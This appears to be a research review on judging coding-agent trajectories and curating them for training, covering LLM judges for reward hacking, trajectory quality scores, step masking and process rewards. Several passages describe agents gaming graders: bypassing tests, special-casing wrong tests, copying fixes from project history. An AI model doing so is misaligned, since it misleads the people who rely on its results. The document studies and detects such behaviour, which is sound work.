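BenchShield, which uses evidence from the test environment as well as the steps, reached 96% accuracy. It was tested on different runs from those behind the 36% figure, so the gap between the two doesn't measure what the extra evidence adds. The 96% also leaves out 18 of 144 runs on which the system gave no verdict, and counting those as errors would lower it to 84%. BenchShield rated none of the 60 runs that contained a deliberate exploit as fully valid, though it misjudged two of them and gave no verdict on eight.

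The choice of cases and the definition could plausibly explain much of the difference between the two studies. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases on programming tasks. The 31 runs in Scale AI's check were similarly unambiguous. Someone could separate the effects by running Scale AI's judges on BenchShield's collection, with and without the extra evidence.

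Neither method works well when an agent remembers something about the fix from its training. When GPT-5.2 recalled a detail of a Django fix this way, OpenAI could tell because the model mentioned it in its reasoning. If the model had not mentioned it, the log would have looked like that of an agent that solved the problem unaided.

### Long runs and single commands

Larger tests of judges give mixed results. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets and tested six low-cost models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and was right 93% of the time.

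Nearly three-quarters of those examples came from two datasets of mostly short answers to coding or writing prompts. On the two datasets of agents using tools over many turns, which are closer to coding-agent trajectories, the four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate. Qwen's accuracy fell from 96% to 80%. Most of the drop came from missed reward hacking, as the share the judges caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. The longer runs may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in other ways, including the kinds of cheating and how people labelled them. The test also excluded the longest runs, those over 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

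Quan and colleagues also varied what the judge could read. On a set of 800 examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.977 with the full record, 0.950 without the judged model's reasoning and 0.645 with the reasoning alone. Most of the information useful to this judge was in the answers and actions. Removing the reasoning raised a much smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849.

Quan and colleagues also trained the small model as a judge, fine-tuning it on labelled examples from five datasets at a time and testing it on the sixth. Its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but its score on one dataset fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A team that trained a judge on known exploits would need to test it on unfamiliar ones before relying on it.

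Finding the exact step is harder than deciding that something is wrong. Li and colleagues at Meta built HackBench to test whether a judge can name the commands involved in reward hacking. It uses 169 runs in which agents carried out machine-learning research. The typical run has 264 commands and more than a million characters of text, and only one command is part of the reward hacking.

HackBench scores this with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. If a run has one offending command and the judge flags both that command and an innocent one, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 65%. GPT-5.6 Sol found almost as many of the offending commands but flagged more innocent ones, and its average was 53%.

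All 169 runs in HackBench contain reward hacking, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a judge would accuse an honest agent. In 128 of the runs, a language model inserted the hacking commands into a real run and then adjusted the later output to match. Li and colleagues did this because natural examples were too few and too similar. However, an inserted command may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent chose itself.

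### When most runs are honest

False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and that a judge flags all 10 but also flags 3.5% of the honest runs, which was Qwen 3.5 Flash's rate in RH-Detect. It would flag about 35 honest runs, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. On a benchmark where most passes are unearned, few of the same judge's flags would be false.

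*FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, handles this in the judge's instructions. Simple rules first pick out suspicious runs, and the instructions then warn the judge that most of these are false positives, which it should throw out. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses a score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes or no. Honest work scores about 0, a first step towards an exploit about 0.3, and a submission that deliberately bypasses the grader at least 0.85. A scale like this separates abandoned attempts, which caused trouble in BenchShield's test, from successful ones.

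Reading a few runs by hand is a poor substitute. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating, and it built an AI tool to search its past evaluations. If 1% of runs involve cheating, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none. People's time is probably better spent reading the runs a judge flags and a random sample of those it clears, because the sample is needed to find out what the judge misses.

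## Does choosing demonstrations by their steps train a better agent?

Supervised fine-tuning usually starts with a strong model, the teacher, which attempts thousands of tasks. A team keeps the runs that pass the tests and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. The training minimises this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid \text{everything before } y_i)$$

The $y_i$ are the $N$ tokens of reasoning and tool calls the teacher wrote, and $p$ is the probability the student gives to each one. Tool results serve only as context. Each of the teacher's tokens counts equally, whether it belongs to the step that found the bug or to one that wasted time.

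Training on run B from the page-count example would teach the student to retry blindly, as the agent did at step 7, but also to examine a failure and change course, as it did at step 4. Rejecting the run removes both lessons, so the student may not be better off. AgentLens's tiers could be used to filter demonstrations, but Sahoo and colleagues only described an experiment to test this. Other researchers have run similar experiments using their own scores.

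### A score for focused runs

*Quality, Not Just Outcome*, an October 2026 paper from Peking University and Huawei, contains the closest match to that experiment. It introduces the Trajectory Quality Score (TQS), which a program computes from the log without a language model. TQS is based on the idea that a good run converges, meaning that the agent narrows its search, does what it says it will do, and changes its approach after an error.

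TQS has seven components, each between 0 and 1. The last two columns give the scores of two passing runs on the same task, from a library called Pygments that colours source code:

| Component | Weight | What earns a high score | 36-step run | 73-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation focus | 0.30 | Tool results become more uniform than they were at the start | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Thought and action | 0.25 | The agent takes the kind of action it has just announced | 0.67 | 0.56 |
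| Narrowing scope | 0.10 | The agent touches fewer and fewer files in the second half | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Tool variety | 0.10 | The agent switches between kinds of action | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Reaction to errors | 0.10 | The agent does something different after an error | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No clear faults | 0.10 | No early stop, missing edit, repeated command or repeated error | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Time of first edit | 0.05 | The first successful edit comes 20–50% of the way through | 0.99 | 0.53 |
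| **TQS** | | | **0.78** | **0.42** |

In the shorter run, the agent reads the code, diagnoses the fault, plans a fix and reviews it. In the longer one, it repeatedly interrupts or kills stalled commands. Observation focus and the reaction to errors account for nearly two-thirds of the gap between the scores.

Observation focus is the least intuitive component. For each tool result, TQS calculates the entropy of its characters, a measure in bits of how unpredictable they are. If $p(c)$ is the share of the text made up of the character $c$, then

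$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

TQS averages this over three steps at a time and compares the lowest average in the run, $\tilde{H}_{\min}$, with the average for the first five results, $\bar{H}_{\text{open}}$:

$$s_{\text{focus}} = 1 - \frac{\tilde{H}_{\min}}{\bar{H}_{\text{open}}}$$

(A negative result counts as 0.) The paper takes a fall in entropy as a sign that the agent has focused on a smaller body of evidence. But short messages have low entropy anyway. The message "1 failed" has eight different characters, so its entropy is exactly 3 bits, while a page of source code usually has more than 4. If the opening results averaged 4.5 bits, three such messages in a row would give a score of 0.33, slightly more than the 73-step run got. The paper acknowledges that an unproductive loop can also lower the entropy, and relies on the components for tool variety and clear faults to catch such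 loops.

For the reaction to errors, TQS looks at the step after each error. It gives half a point if the agent switches to a different type of action. The other half depends on how far the files in the two steps, $F_t$ and $F_{t+1}$, differ:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{action type changes}] + 1 - \frac{|F_{t+1} \cap F_t|}{|F_{t+1} \cup F_t|}\right)$$

Run B's blind retry would get the full score here ($d_t = 1$), because running the checks and editing the source are different types of action and share no files. If the agent had used another terminal command to open the failure at step 4, the type of action would not have changed, and its most sensible step would have scored at most 0.5. This component detects when an agent repeats a failing command, but not when it guesses.

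The time of the first edit depends on $u$, the share of the run that comes before it:

$$s_{\text{edit}} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(u)^2}{0.08}\right)$$

Here $d(u)$ is the distance from $u$ to the range 0.2 to 0.5, and is 0 inside it. Run A makes its first edit halfway through and scores 1. Run B makes its first edit after one step out of eight and scores 0.93. This score has a weight of only 0.05, so the difference hardly affects the total.

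None of the seven components measures whether the agent tested its patch. On one task from the mokapot project, two agents made the same one-line fix. The agent with the lower TQS had reproduced the bug, run the existing test and added tests for unusual cases, while the other had only read the code.

As with AgentLens, the components had to help tell passing runs from failing ones. The developers compared a pass and a failure on the same task to remove differences in task difficulty, and the finished score ranks the pass higher in 73% of such pairs. In a check that AgentLens lacks, five software-engineering students compared passing runs on the same task without seeing the scores. The developers set aside 176 pairs where the verdict changed with the order of presentation. In the remaining 724, the students' preferences matched TQS 78.7% of the time. Only one student judged each pair, so we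 don't know how often two students would have agreed.

### Training on the best and worst runs

The training runs came from a public collection in which a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on coding tasks in OpenHands. The collection has 155,144 passing runs, but a limit of 32,768 tokens per run left only 38,382. From these, the researchers selected several sets of 1,024 runs, with controls to keep the mix of tasks, projects and sources similar. They fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on each set and tested the results on SWE-bench Verified:

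| Training set | Score | Tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.4% | 122 |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% | 109 |
| Shortest runs | 24.2% | 121 |
| Random passing runs | 24.8% | 124 |
| Best on "no clear faults" alone | 25.2% | 126 |
| High TQS, with lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% | 135 |
| Highest TQS | 27.6% | 138 |
| Highest ratings from GPT-4o | 28.4% | 142 |

The GPT-4o judge rated each run's planning, grounding in evidence, reflection after failures and efficiency from 1 to 5. It did not see the reference patch or the test results. Choosing short runs did not help, and most of the gain remained when run lengths were matched. TQS must therefore measure something besides length.

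The judge's ratings cost about $2,750 for the 38,382 runs, by the paper's estimate. Computing TQS for all 258,134 runs in the original collection, including failures, takes about three hours of processor time and costs 10 to 20 cents. But judges have become cheaper. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) paid about $0.004 to score each run with GPT-5.6 Luna. At that price the judge would cost around $150, which is small next to the cost of training many models.

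The fine-tuned models also took different numbers of steps. On the test tasks, the model trained on high-TQS runs averaged 51 steps, compared with 58 for the model trained on random runs and 63 for the model trained on the lowest-TQS runs. This is good evidence that models pick up some habits from the runs they imitate. But the model trained on high-TQS runs didn't learn to react to errors as those runs did. The runs averaged 0.83 for reaction to errors, while the model scored only 0.19, below the 0.27 of the model trained on random runs.

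### Could the gain be chance?

With 500 test tasks, a score near 25% has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{500}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score, or about 2.7 points. The gain from choosing high-TQS runs over random ones was 2.8 points, about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 5.8-point gap between the highest and lowest sets is about two standard errors, which is more convincing. The GPT-4o judge's lead over TQS was only four tasks.

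All the models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more precise. Suppose the high-TQS and random models had different results on 60 tasks, with the first solving 37 of them and the second solving the other 23. The standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the gain would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

These calculations cover only the uncertainty from having 500 tasks. The researchers trained one model per set, and training the same model again on the same data could give a different score. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, evaluated 78 experimental conditions with three random seeds each. The standard deviation within a condition ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. In some cases, the best method differed between two seeds. They recommend treating gains below two or three points with scepticism when there are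 only three seeds, and this comparison had only one per set.

Two other results in the TQS paper look like noise. The researchers claim that selection helps more on harder tasks, with the gap between the high-TQS and random sets reaching 4.5 points in the hardest group. The percentages fit a group of 45 tasks, so the gap is three solved tasks against one. The researchers also removed one component of the score at a time. Without the component for thought and action, the selected runs produced a model that scored 23.0%, below random selection. It would be surprising if the other six components were harmful on their own but useful in combination with this one. A simpler explanation is that results can move by several points for reasons unrelated to the selection.

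### Filters that gained more

Several other studies also found that selected runs beat random ones, sometimes by much more. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, started with 32,161 passing runs and kept a tenth of them. Their score is the average of five parts:

- whether the agent looked at the code before its first edit and ran a check after its last
- how often its tool calls succeeded, relative to other runs
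- whether it ever made the same call twice in a row
- whether it found the answer in the project's history before editing
- how far its patch exceeded the reference patch in size

They also grouped similar issues together and chose the best runs from each group, to avoid training on many versions of the same problem. A second stage works on parts of runs, and these results leave it out:

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Random 10% | Selected 10% | All passing runs |
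|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Verified | 25.2% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Verified | 40.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 44.8% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Pro | 8.2% | 9.2% | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Pro | 11.2% | 10.8% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Pro | 29.6% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 31.1% |

Agents trained on the selected runs beat those trained on random ones by 3.7 to 12.2 points, a gap too large and consistent to be explained by the choice of test tasks. But part of the gain may come from the wider range of issues in the selected set, because the random set was not grouped this way. Zheng and colleagues also chose 10% after trying four sizes with Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified, so that row of the table is slightly biased in favour of selection.

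The score also deducts the same amount for very different faults. Run D, which copied its fix from the project's history, would lose a fifth of the available points, as would a run in which the agent listed the same directory twice in a row. A team that wanted to keep copied fixes out of its training data would do better to reject such runs outright.

MetaCurate uses language models to write the filter instead of a fixed formula. One model proposes changes to the filter, which consists of a list of criteria and a way of combining them. A second model compares pairs of runs and picks the one in each pair that would be the better training example. MetaCurate keeps a change only if it brings the filter's ranking clearly closer to the second model's choices. The finished filter then scores each run separately.

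Kim and colleagues applied this to two collections, one of 4,286 runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro and one of 17,220 from Nvidia's Nemotron data, and trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on each selection:

| Training set | DeepSeek runs | Nemotron runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| 1,000 random runs | 61.7% | 52.9% |
| 1,000 passing runs | 61.9% | 54.4% |
| 1,000 chosen by handwritten rules | 63.1% | 54.4% |
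| 1,000 chosen by MetaCurate | 64.0% | 56.5% |
| All runs | 63.1% | 54.0% |

Each score is the average of three evaluations of a single trained model, so the study measures how much results vary between evaluations but not between training runs. MetaCurate beat training on passing runs by 2.1 points in both collections, and by 1.0 point with a 27-billion-parameter student. Any one of these gains might be due to chance, but MetaCurate led in all three comparisons.

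Which collection the runs came from mattered more than how they were selected within it. Training on random runs from DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a score 8.8 points higher than training on random Nemotron runs, although the training settings may have differed too. A team with a weak set of runs might gain more by collecting new ones from a better teacher than by selecting among those it has.

MetaCurate's filter also doesn't test process alone, since its judge can consider anything in a run. Given one passing run and one failed run, the judge still preferred the failed one 28.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues note that a failed run may contain, for example, a sound diagnosis or a useful test.

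Outside coding, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, tested selection on agents that do office work, plan travel, analyse financial data and so on. Claude Opus 4.8 graded every turn of a run for whether it served the goal, avoided waste, used the available information and checked its results. They then trained three Qwen3 models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for the highest process scores. The number of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, out of 229, rose from 34 to 44 for the smallest model, from 57 to 73 for the middle one and from 67 to 86 for the largest. (The paper doesn't label these figures as counts, but as percentages they would put the largest model above Claude Opus 4.7.)

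An attempt counted as solved only if its process score was also high enough, so the same kind of grading selected the training data and helped decide which attempts passed. The average task score is a fairer measure because it leaves process out. It rose by 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 at all three model sizes, about twice what random successful runs had added to the untrained models. However, WildClawBench, a set of tasks for personal-assistant agents, supplied some of the training runs and some of the tasks that Wu and colleagues adapted for their test. If the filter picked more runs from that source than random sampling did, part of the gain could come from familiarity with the tasks.

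### When quantity mattered more

Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, reached a less favourable conclusion in July. LoRA, which the TQS experiment also used, saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. Han trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 16 configurations, apparently using the same collection as SWE-Prime, since the numbers of total and passing runs match. Doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 runs cut the loss by about 12.7%, while choosing the best 500 instead of a random 500 cut it by only 0.7%. With 2,000 runs, the advantage of selection grew to 3.6%.

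The loss is the quantity that training minimises, calculated here on runs the student had not seen, and it measures how well the student predicts the teacher's next token. For the two sets of 2,000, the student gave each correct token an average probability of about 69% with selection and 68% without. Han did not measure how many tasks the models could solve, because models of this size solve only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified.

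The main test set also favours selection, because it consists of the top 10% of runs by the same quality score. On a random test set, the advantage disappears:

| Test runs | Loss after 2,000 random runs | Loss after 2,000 best runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by quality | 0.387 | 0.373 |
| Random | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Bottom 10% by quality | 0.419 | 0.427 |

Both students predicted the high-quality runs best. The one trained on the best runs had the lower loss on high-quality runs, while the one trained on random runs had the lower loss on low-quality runs. These losses don't show which student would be the better agent, because a model that had learned not to retry blindly should have a higher loss on runs full of blind retries. None of the 16 models learned to write tool calls in the required format, so none could have worked as an agent without extra software to correct the format.

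The advantage of quantity is also hard to interpret. Every model went through its training set twice, so doubling the set also doubled the amount of training. Han's results show that a small model gets better at imitation with more examples and more training, but they leave open whether selection produces agents that solve more tasks.

SWE-Prime provides a more direct comparison because it tests training sets of different sizes. When Zheng and colleagues doubled the selected runs from 5% to 10% of the collection, Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 50.2%. Training on 10% chosen by score gave a result 9.0 points higher than training on a random 10%, and the selected 5% also outperformed the random 10%.

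### Training on runs that no test has checked

If a run is valuable for its steps, it may not matter much whether its patch is correct. Shen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tested something close to this idea by training an agent, SERA, without running any tests on the patches.

They pointed a teacher model at a random function and told it, in vague terms, that there was a certain type of bug there. The teacher made some change, and then wrote a description of it in the style of a real request. In a second run, the teacher saw only that description and tried to make the same change. The overlap between the two patches, $P_1$ and $P_2$, gives a rough check:

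$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

If the second patch contains three of the four changed lines in the first, $r$ is 0.75. Even an $r$ of 1 means only that the teacher repeated its own change, which may have been wrong.

Shen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on second runs selected at four levels of overlap, from no requirement to a complete match. With up to 7,400 runs, they found no significant difference between the levels ($p = 0.066$). They ran only three evaluations per level, so they could have missed a difference of two or three points. But unverified runs did at least as well as the rest, and the final model, trained on 25,000 of them, scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 24.4% before training.

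This supports the idea that students learn mainly from how the teacher works, but it doesn't show that every way of choosing runs helps. When Shen and colleagues removed runs with large patches or long tool outputs from their general collection, the score stayed within 0.3 points of 44%. The same filters seemed to help when they trained an agent for a single project, but the best combination of filters varied by project.

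The teacher's written reasoning before each action mattered far more. Removing it and keeping only the tool calls lowered the score from 41% to 23%. A model's written reasoning can be very useful to imitate, even though it may be an unreliable guide to why the model acted.

Other studies disagree about whether to keep failed runs. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trained agents to do machine-learning research, training only on runs that improved on a baseline worked better than training on all of them. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found mixed effects from removing failures in two other settings, question answering and a text-based household game. Failure may mean different things in these studies. A SERA run with a poor match can still be competent programming, while a research run that makes a model worse may have little worth copying.

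### What could explain the differences

Studies disagree partly because they compare selection with different alternatives. Training on selected runs usually produces a better agent than training on an equal number of random runs, but it doesn't reliably beat training on the whole collection. In SWE-Prime, the selected tenth did better than all the passing runs in two of six comparisons and slightly worse in the other four. Selecting whole runs looks most useful when a team has far more runs than it can train on. A team with only a thousand runs would probably gain more from collecting more.

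The filter's strictness also matters. The TQS experiment kept fewer than 3% of the eligible runs, whereas removing AgentLens's lucky passes would discard only about a tenth of passing runs. The closest comparison in the TQS results is the set chosen only for having no clear faults. The agent trained on it solved two more tasks than the agent trained on the random set. If most passing runs are reasonably good, removing the worst few may do little to improve the average.

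The benefit may also depend on how strong the student model is. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, compared ordinary training on passing runs with a method that selects both runs and parts of runs. The selective method's advantage was 9.0 points for a 30-billion-parameter model, 5.4 for one of about 100 billion, and 3.0 and 3.6 for two larger models. Some of the smallest model's gain came from learning to write commands that would run, which stronger models can already do. But ClawTrack's gains in task score were about the same at every size, and the TQS researchers found no stable differences with a 7-billion-parameter model. None of the students was close in strength to the leading models of late 2026.

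Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified in the TQS experiment and 44.8% in SWE-Prime's. Both experiments used OpenHands to generate their training runs, but with different limits and settings. Some of the gain from training may come from familiarity with a particular set-up, and a run that teaches the set-up well may not be the best one for teaching debugging.

A strict filter can also reduce variety. While developing TQS, the researchers tried a component that rewarded agents for exploring first and editing later. It met their numerical criteria, but they dropped it because 99.9% of the thousand or so highest-scoring runs then followed that pattern. Zheng and colleagues' grouping of issues helps keep whole types of problem from being lost, but the selected runs could still all use the same approach.

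Examples of recovery from errors are probably the most important thing a filter might remove. In the command-line study described earlier, successful runs often contained mistakes, and the agents that succeeded were much more likely to respond to signs of trouble. A student trained only on smooth runs gets few examples of this. The TQS experiment excluded three-quarters of the passing runs, mostly for being too long, and the paper acknowledges that these may contain useful recoveries.

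Two findings suggest that longer runs are worth keeping. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) got the best results, among several filters, from one that required a minimum number of turns. Shen and colleagues found that runs slightly too long for the training window, with the last few steps cut off, made better examples than runs that fitted (43.0% against 40.6%). They suggest that longer runs may come from harder tasks. However, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found that cutting the last steps of very long runs improved accuracy slightly, which it explains by saying that these steps often come from a struggling teacher.

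A filter could try to distinguish a recovery from a struggle, but existing scores do this poorly. Error handling has a weight of only 0.10 in TQS, and a blind guess can get full marks for it. A direct test would use three sets of passing runs on the same tasks: one with no errors, one where the agent diagnosed and fixed an error, and one where it kept guessing until something worked. Training several students on each set would show whether recoveries are worth their extra length.

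Changing how a team collects runs may be as useful as filtering them afterwards. *SWE-Trail* (2026) uses earlier attempts to decide where in a new run the teacher should try more than one action, executes the candidates briefly, and continues with the most promising. A 124-billion-parameter student trained on these runs outscored one trained on independently collected runs by 2.3 points on a multilingual version of SWE-bench and 1.6 points on SWE-bench Pro. Choosing the continuation at random lowered the score, so the benefit didn't come just from the extra effort on each run.

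## What happens when single steps are corrected or rewarded in training?

If training keeps or drops whole runs, it can't keep the useful step 4 in run B without also keeping the blind retry at step 7. Methods that work on single steps leave the bad step out of the training loss, replace it with a better one or, in reinforcement learning, reward each step separately.

### Leaving steps out

The simplest method is masking. The student still reads the whole run as context, but the loss skips the tokens in the masked steps:

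$$L = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log p(y_i \mid \text{everything before } y_i)}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 0 for a token in a masked step and 1 for every other token. The student can then learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) masks steps that caused tool errors, such as a call with invalid arguments, and reports a gain of more than two points. A program finds these steps by searching for error messages, but it ignores errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, so it would mask nothing in run B. *SWE-MeM* (2026) uses similar rules to mask empty, repetitive or truncated messages.

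Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, had a language model judge each step so that they could train on the good parts of failed runs. On SWE-bench Verified, dropping the failed runs raised the score by 2.4 points compared with training on all runs in full. Keeping the failed runs but masking their bad steps raised it by 3.7 points over the same baseline, to 32.2%. The 1.3-point difference between the two methods is six or seven tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance.

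It isn't always clear which steps to mask. In run B, the edits at steps 2 and 5 were wrong and the one at step 7 was right, but the agent made the step 7 edit blindly, without opening the second failure. A judge that scores only correctness would mask steps 2 and 5 and teach the student to retry blindly. A judge that scores whether the agent had a good reason for each step would mask step 7, and the student would never learn the edit that fixed the bug. A version of run B in which the agent opens the second failure before editing again would be better, but masking can't add a step.

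### Rewriting a run with the help of the known fix

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and three universities, introduces P2T, a method that can add one. P2T uses the reference patch to steer the teacher while it works. A model that has seen the answer may write steps that assume it, and a student that imitates those steps would learn to reach conclusions before it has evidence for them.

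P2T therefore balances two goals. Each step should uncover something the fix depends on and follow from what the agent has already seen (effectiveness), and the run should be short (efficiency). These goals conflict because careful investigation makes runs longer, and shortening runs aggressively encourages the agent to skip ahead without evidence.

The method first works backwards from the patch. One language-model agent lists the facts and intermediate results a developer would need before the fix made sense, along with an action that would reveal each one. A second agent removes anything that gives the fix away. The remaining items, typically 18 per task, form a graph that shows which depend on which.

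One task comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A user asked for the rules of one security group and got the rules of every group, because a function misread the user's filter. The fix changes one line to call a helper function. The second agent deleted the item "the fix is to call the helper" but kept the fact that a neighbouring function already uses it.

P2T then builds the run forwards:

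1. The teacher, which can't see the patch, continues the run for ten steps, and does this twice.
2. In each continuation, an editor model may rewrite one step so that it leads towards an item in the graph. The teacher then carries on from there.
3. A program checks that every file or function named in the rewritten step has already appeared in the run. A language model checks that the reasoning follows from what the agent has seen.
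4. P2T picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps the first half and repeats the process.

For each step, progress is

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{items newly established}}{\text{items within reach before the step}}$$

A step scores zero if it establishes an item whose prerequisites are still missing. In the moto run, the editor had the agent check how the neighbouring function reads its filters, which established one of the four items within reach. Two of the teacher's later steps established one of five and one of four. The total was $0.25 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.70$, above the minimum of 0.5. The agent then made the one-line fix. In the original run, it had spent about 100 more steps changing the wrong part of the code and had broken an existing test.

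These checks show that a step is reasonable, but not that an agent without the answer would have chosen it over other reasonable steps. Looking at a neighbouring function is a good general habit, but other rewritten steps may be lucky guesses, which a student can't learn to make.

### Better steps or more runs?

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 students on tasks from SWE-Gym and tested them on SWE-bench Verified:

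| Student and teacher | Passing runs | Passing runs, tool errors masked | P2T, same number of runs | P2T, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder | 39.6% | 40.6% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0% | 36.2% | 37.6% | 43.2% |
| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8% | 35.4% | 36.6% | 42.8% |

Most of P2T's gain came with its larger number of training runs. The teachers passed the tests on only 30–35% of the training tasks without help, so ordinary filtering left no runs to train on for the rest. With equal numbers of runs, P2T's advantage over ordinary passing runs was 0.8 to 2.8 points, or 4 to 14 tasks. Any one of these four differences could be chance, but all of them favor P2T, as do the four on the smaller benchmark SWE-bench Lite. P2T's equal-sized sets also included tasks that the teacher couldn't solve without help, so the advantage may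 not come entirely from better steps.

Four rounds of ordinary attempts without the patch used about 20% more computing than P2T but produced passing runs on only 34.3% of the training tasks. The student trained on those runs scored 43.2%, compared with 50.4% for the student trained with P2T.

An experiment that removed the checks on rewritten steps gives better evidence that justified steps matter. With the other settings unchanged, the 32B student's score fell by 7.2 points and the 14B student's by 8.2. Picking at random among equally effective continuations, instead of taking the shortest, lowered the 32B student's score by only 1.6 points. The students also learned the style of the runs they were trained on. On the test tasks it solved, the 32B student trained on P2T runs took about 10% fewer steps than the one trained on ordinary passing runs.

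### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Azarbal and colleagues showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) that a demonstration can end in honest, correct code and still teach a bad habit. They gave GPT-4o-mini small programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt told it to do this if necessary, and it did 28% of the time.

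They kept only honest solutions, which a language model and then a person had checked. They then trained the same model on these solutions without the system prompt, and it added special cases on new problems of the same kind more often than before. When they kept the system prompt during training, the rate fell.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the code. It mentioned the tests in half of the training examples, included an intention to pass them in 32% and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered a workaround for the tests' incorrect expectations before writing the correct function. But the experiment didn't include training on the code alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible.

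The effect also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same examples, but still more than they did when the system prompt stayed in. Azarbal and colleagues say that changing the prompt in this way is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

For coding agents, the result means that filtering by outcomes, or even by actions, can miss unwanted reasoning. Suppose an agent considers copying the fix from the project's history, decides against it and solves the bug properly. Its patch and actions are both clean, but a student model trained on the trajectory would still learn to consider copying. A team could mask that thought during training. Removing all the reasoning would probably hurt performance too much, judging by how far SERA's score fell without it.

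### Rewarding each step

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions in its better-scoring attempts more likely. If the only reward is the test result, every step in an attempt gets the same credit. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an attempt can have hundreds of steps, and that a single pass or fail at the end gives little information about which steps helped. If every attempt at a task fails, training has no better-scoring attempt to reinforce.

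A reward model can replace or supplement the tests, but many such models still judge the whole attempt. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes one that reads the full trajectory and predicts whether the patch resolves the issue, answering YES or NO. Its score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

$$r = \frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{YES}) + p(\text{NO})}$$

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.75. This is more informative than a yes or no, but it still doesn't show which step helped. *SWE-World* (2026) adds that such scores are hard to interpret and can be sensitive to long, noisy trajectories. The predictions can also be poor. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a newer model of this kind was right on 78% of one group of runs but only 62% of another. Always giving the more common answer would have been right on 68% of the second group.

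A process reward model scores individual steps. The one in *SWE-TRACE* uses a written rubric. *SWE-MILE* (2026) measures progress directly, by tracking how much of the relevant code the agent has seen ($N_t$) and how many of the originally failing tests now pass ($V_t$). In its simplest form, the reward for a step is the change in a weighted sum of the two:

$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}, \qquad \Phi_t = w_N N_t + w_V V_t$$

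With equal weights of 0.5, an agent gains 0.5 for opening the only relevant file and nothing for opening it again. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) also avoids a learned reward model, by returning to an earlier point in a run, trying a different action and checking the result.

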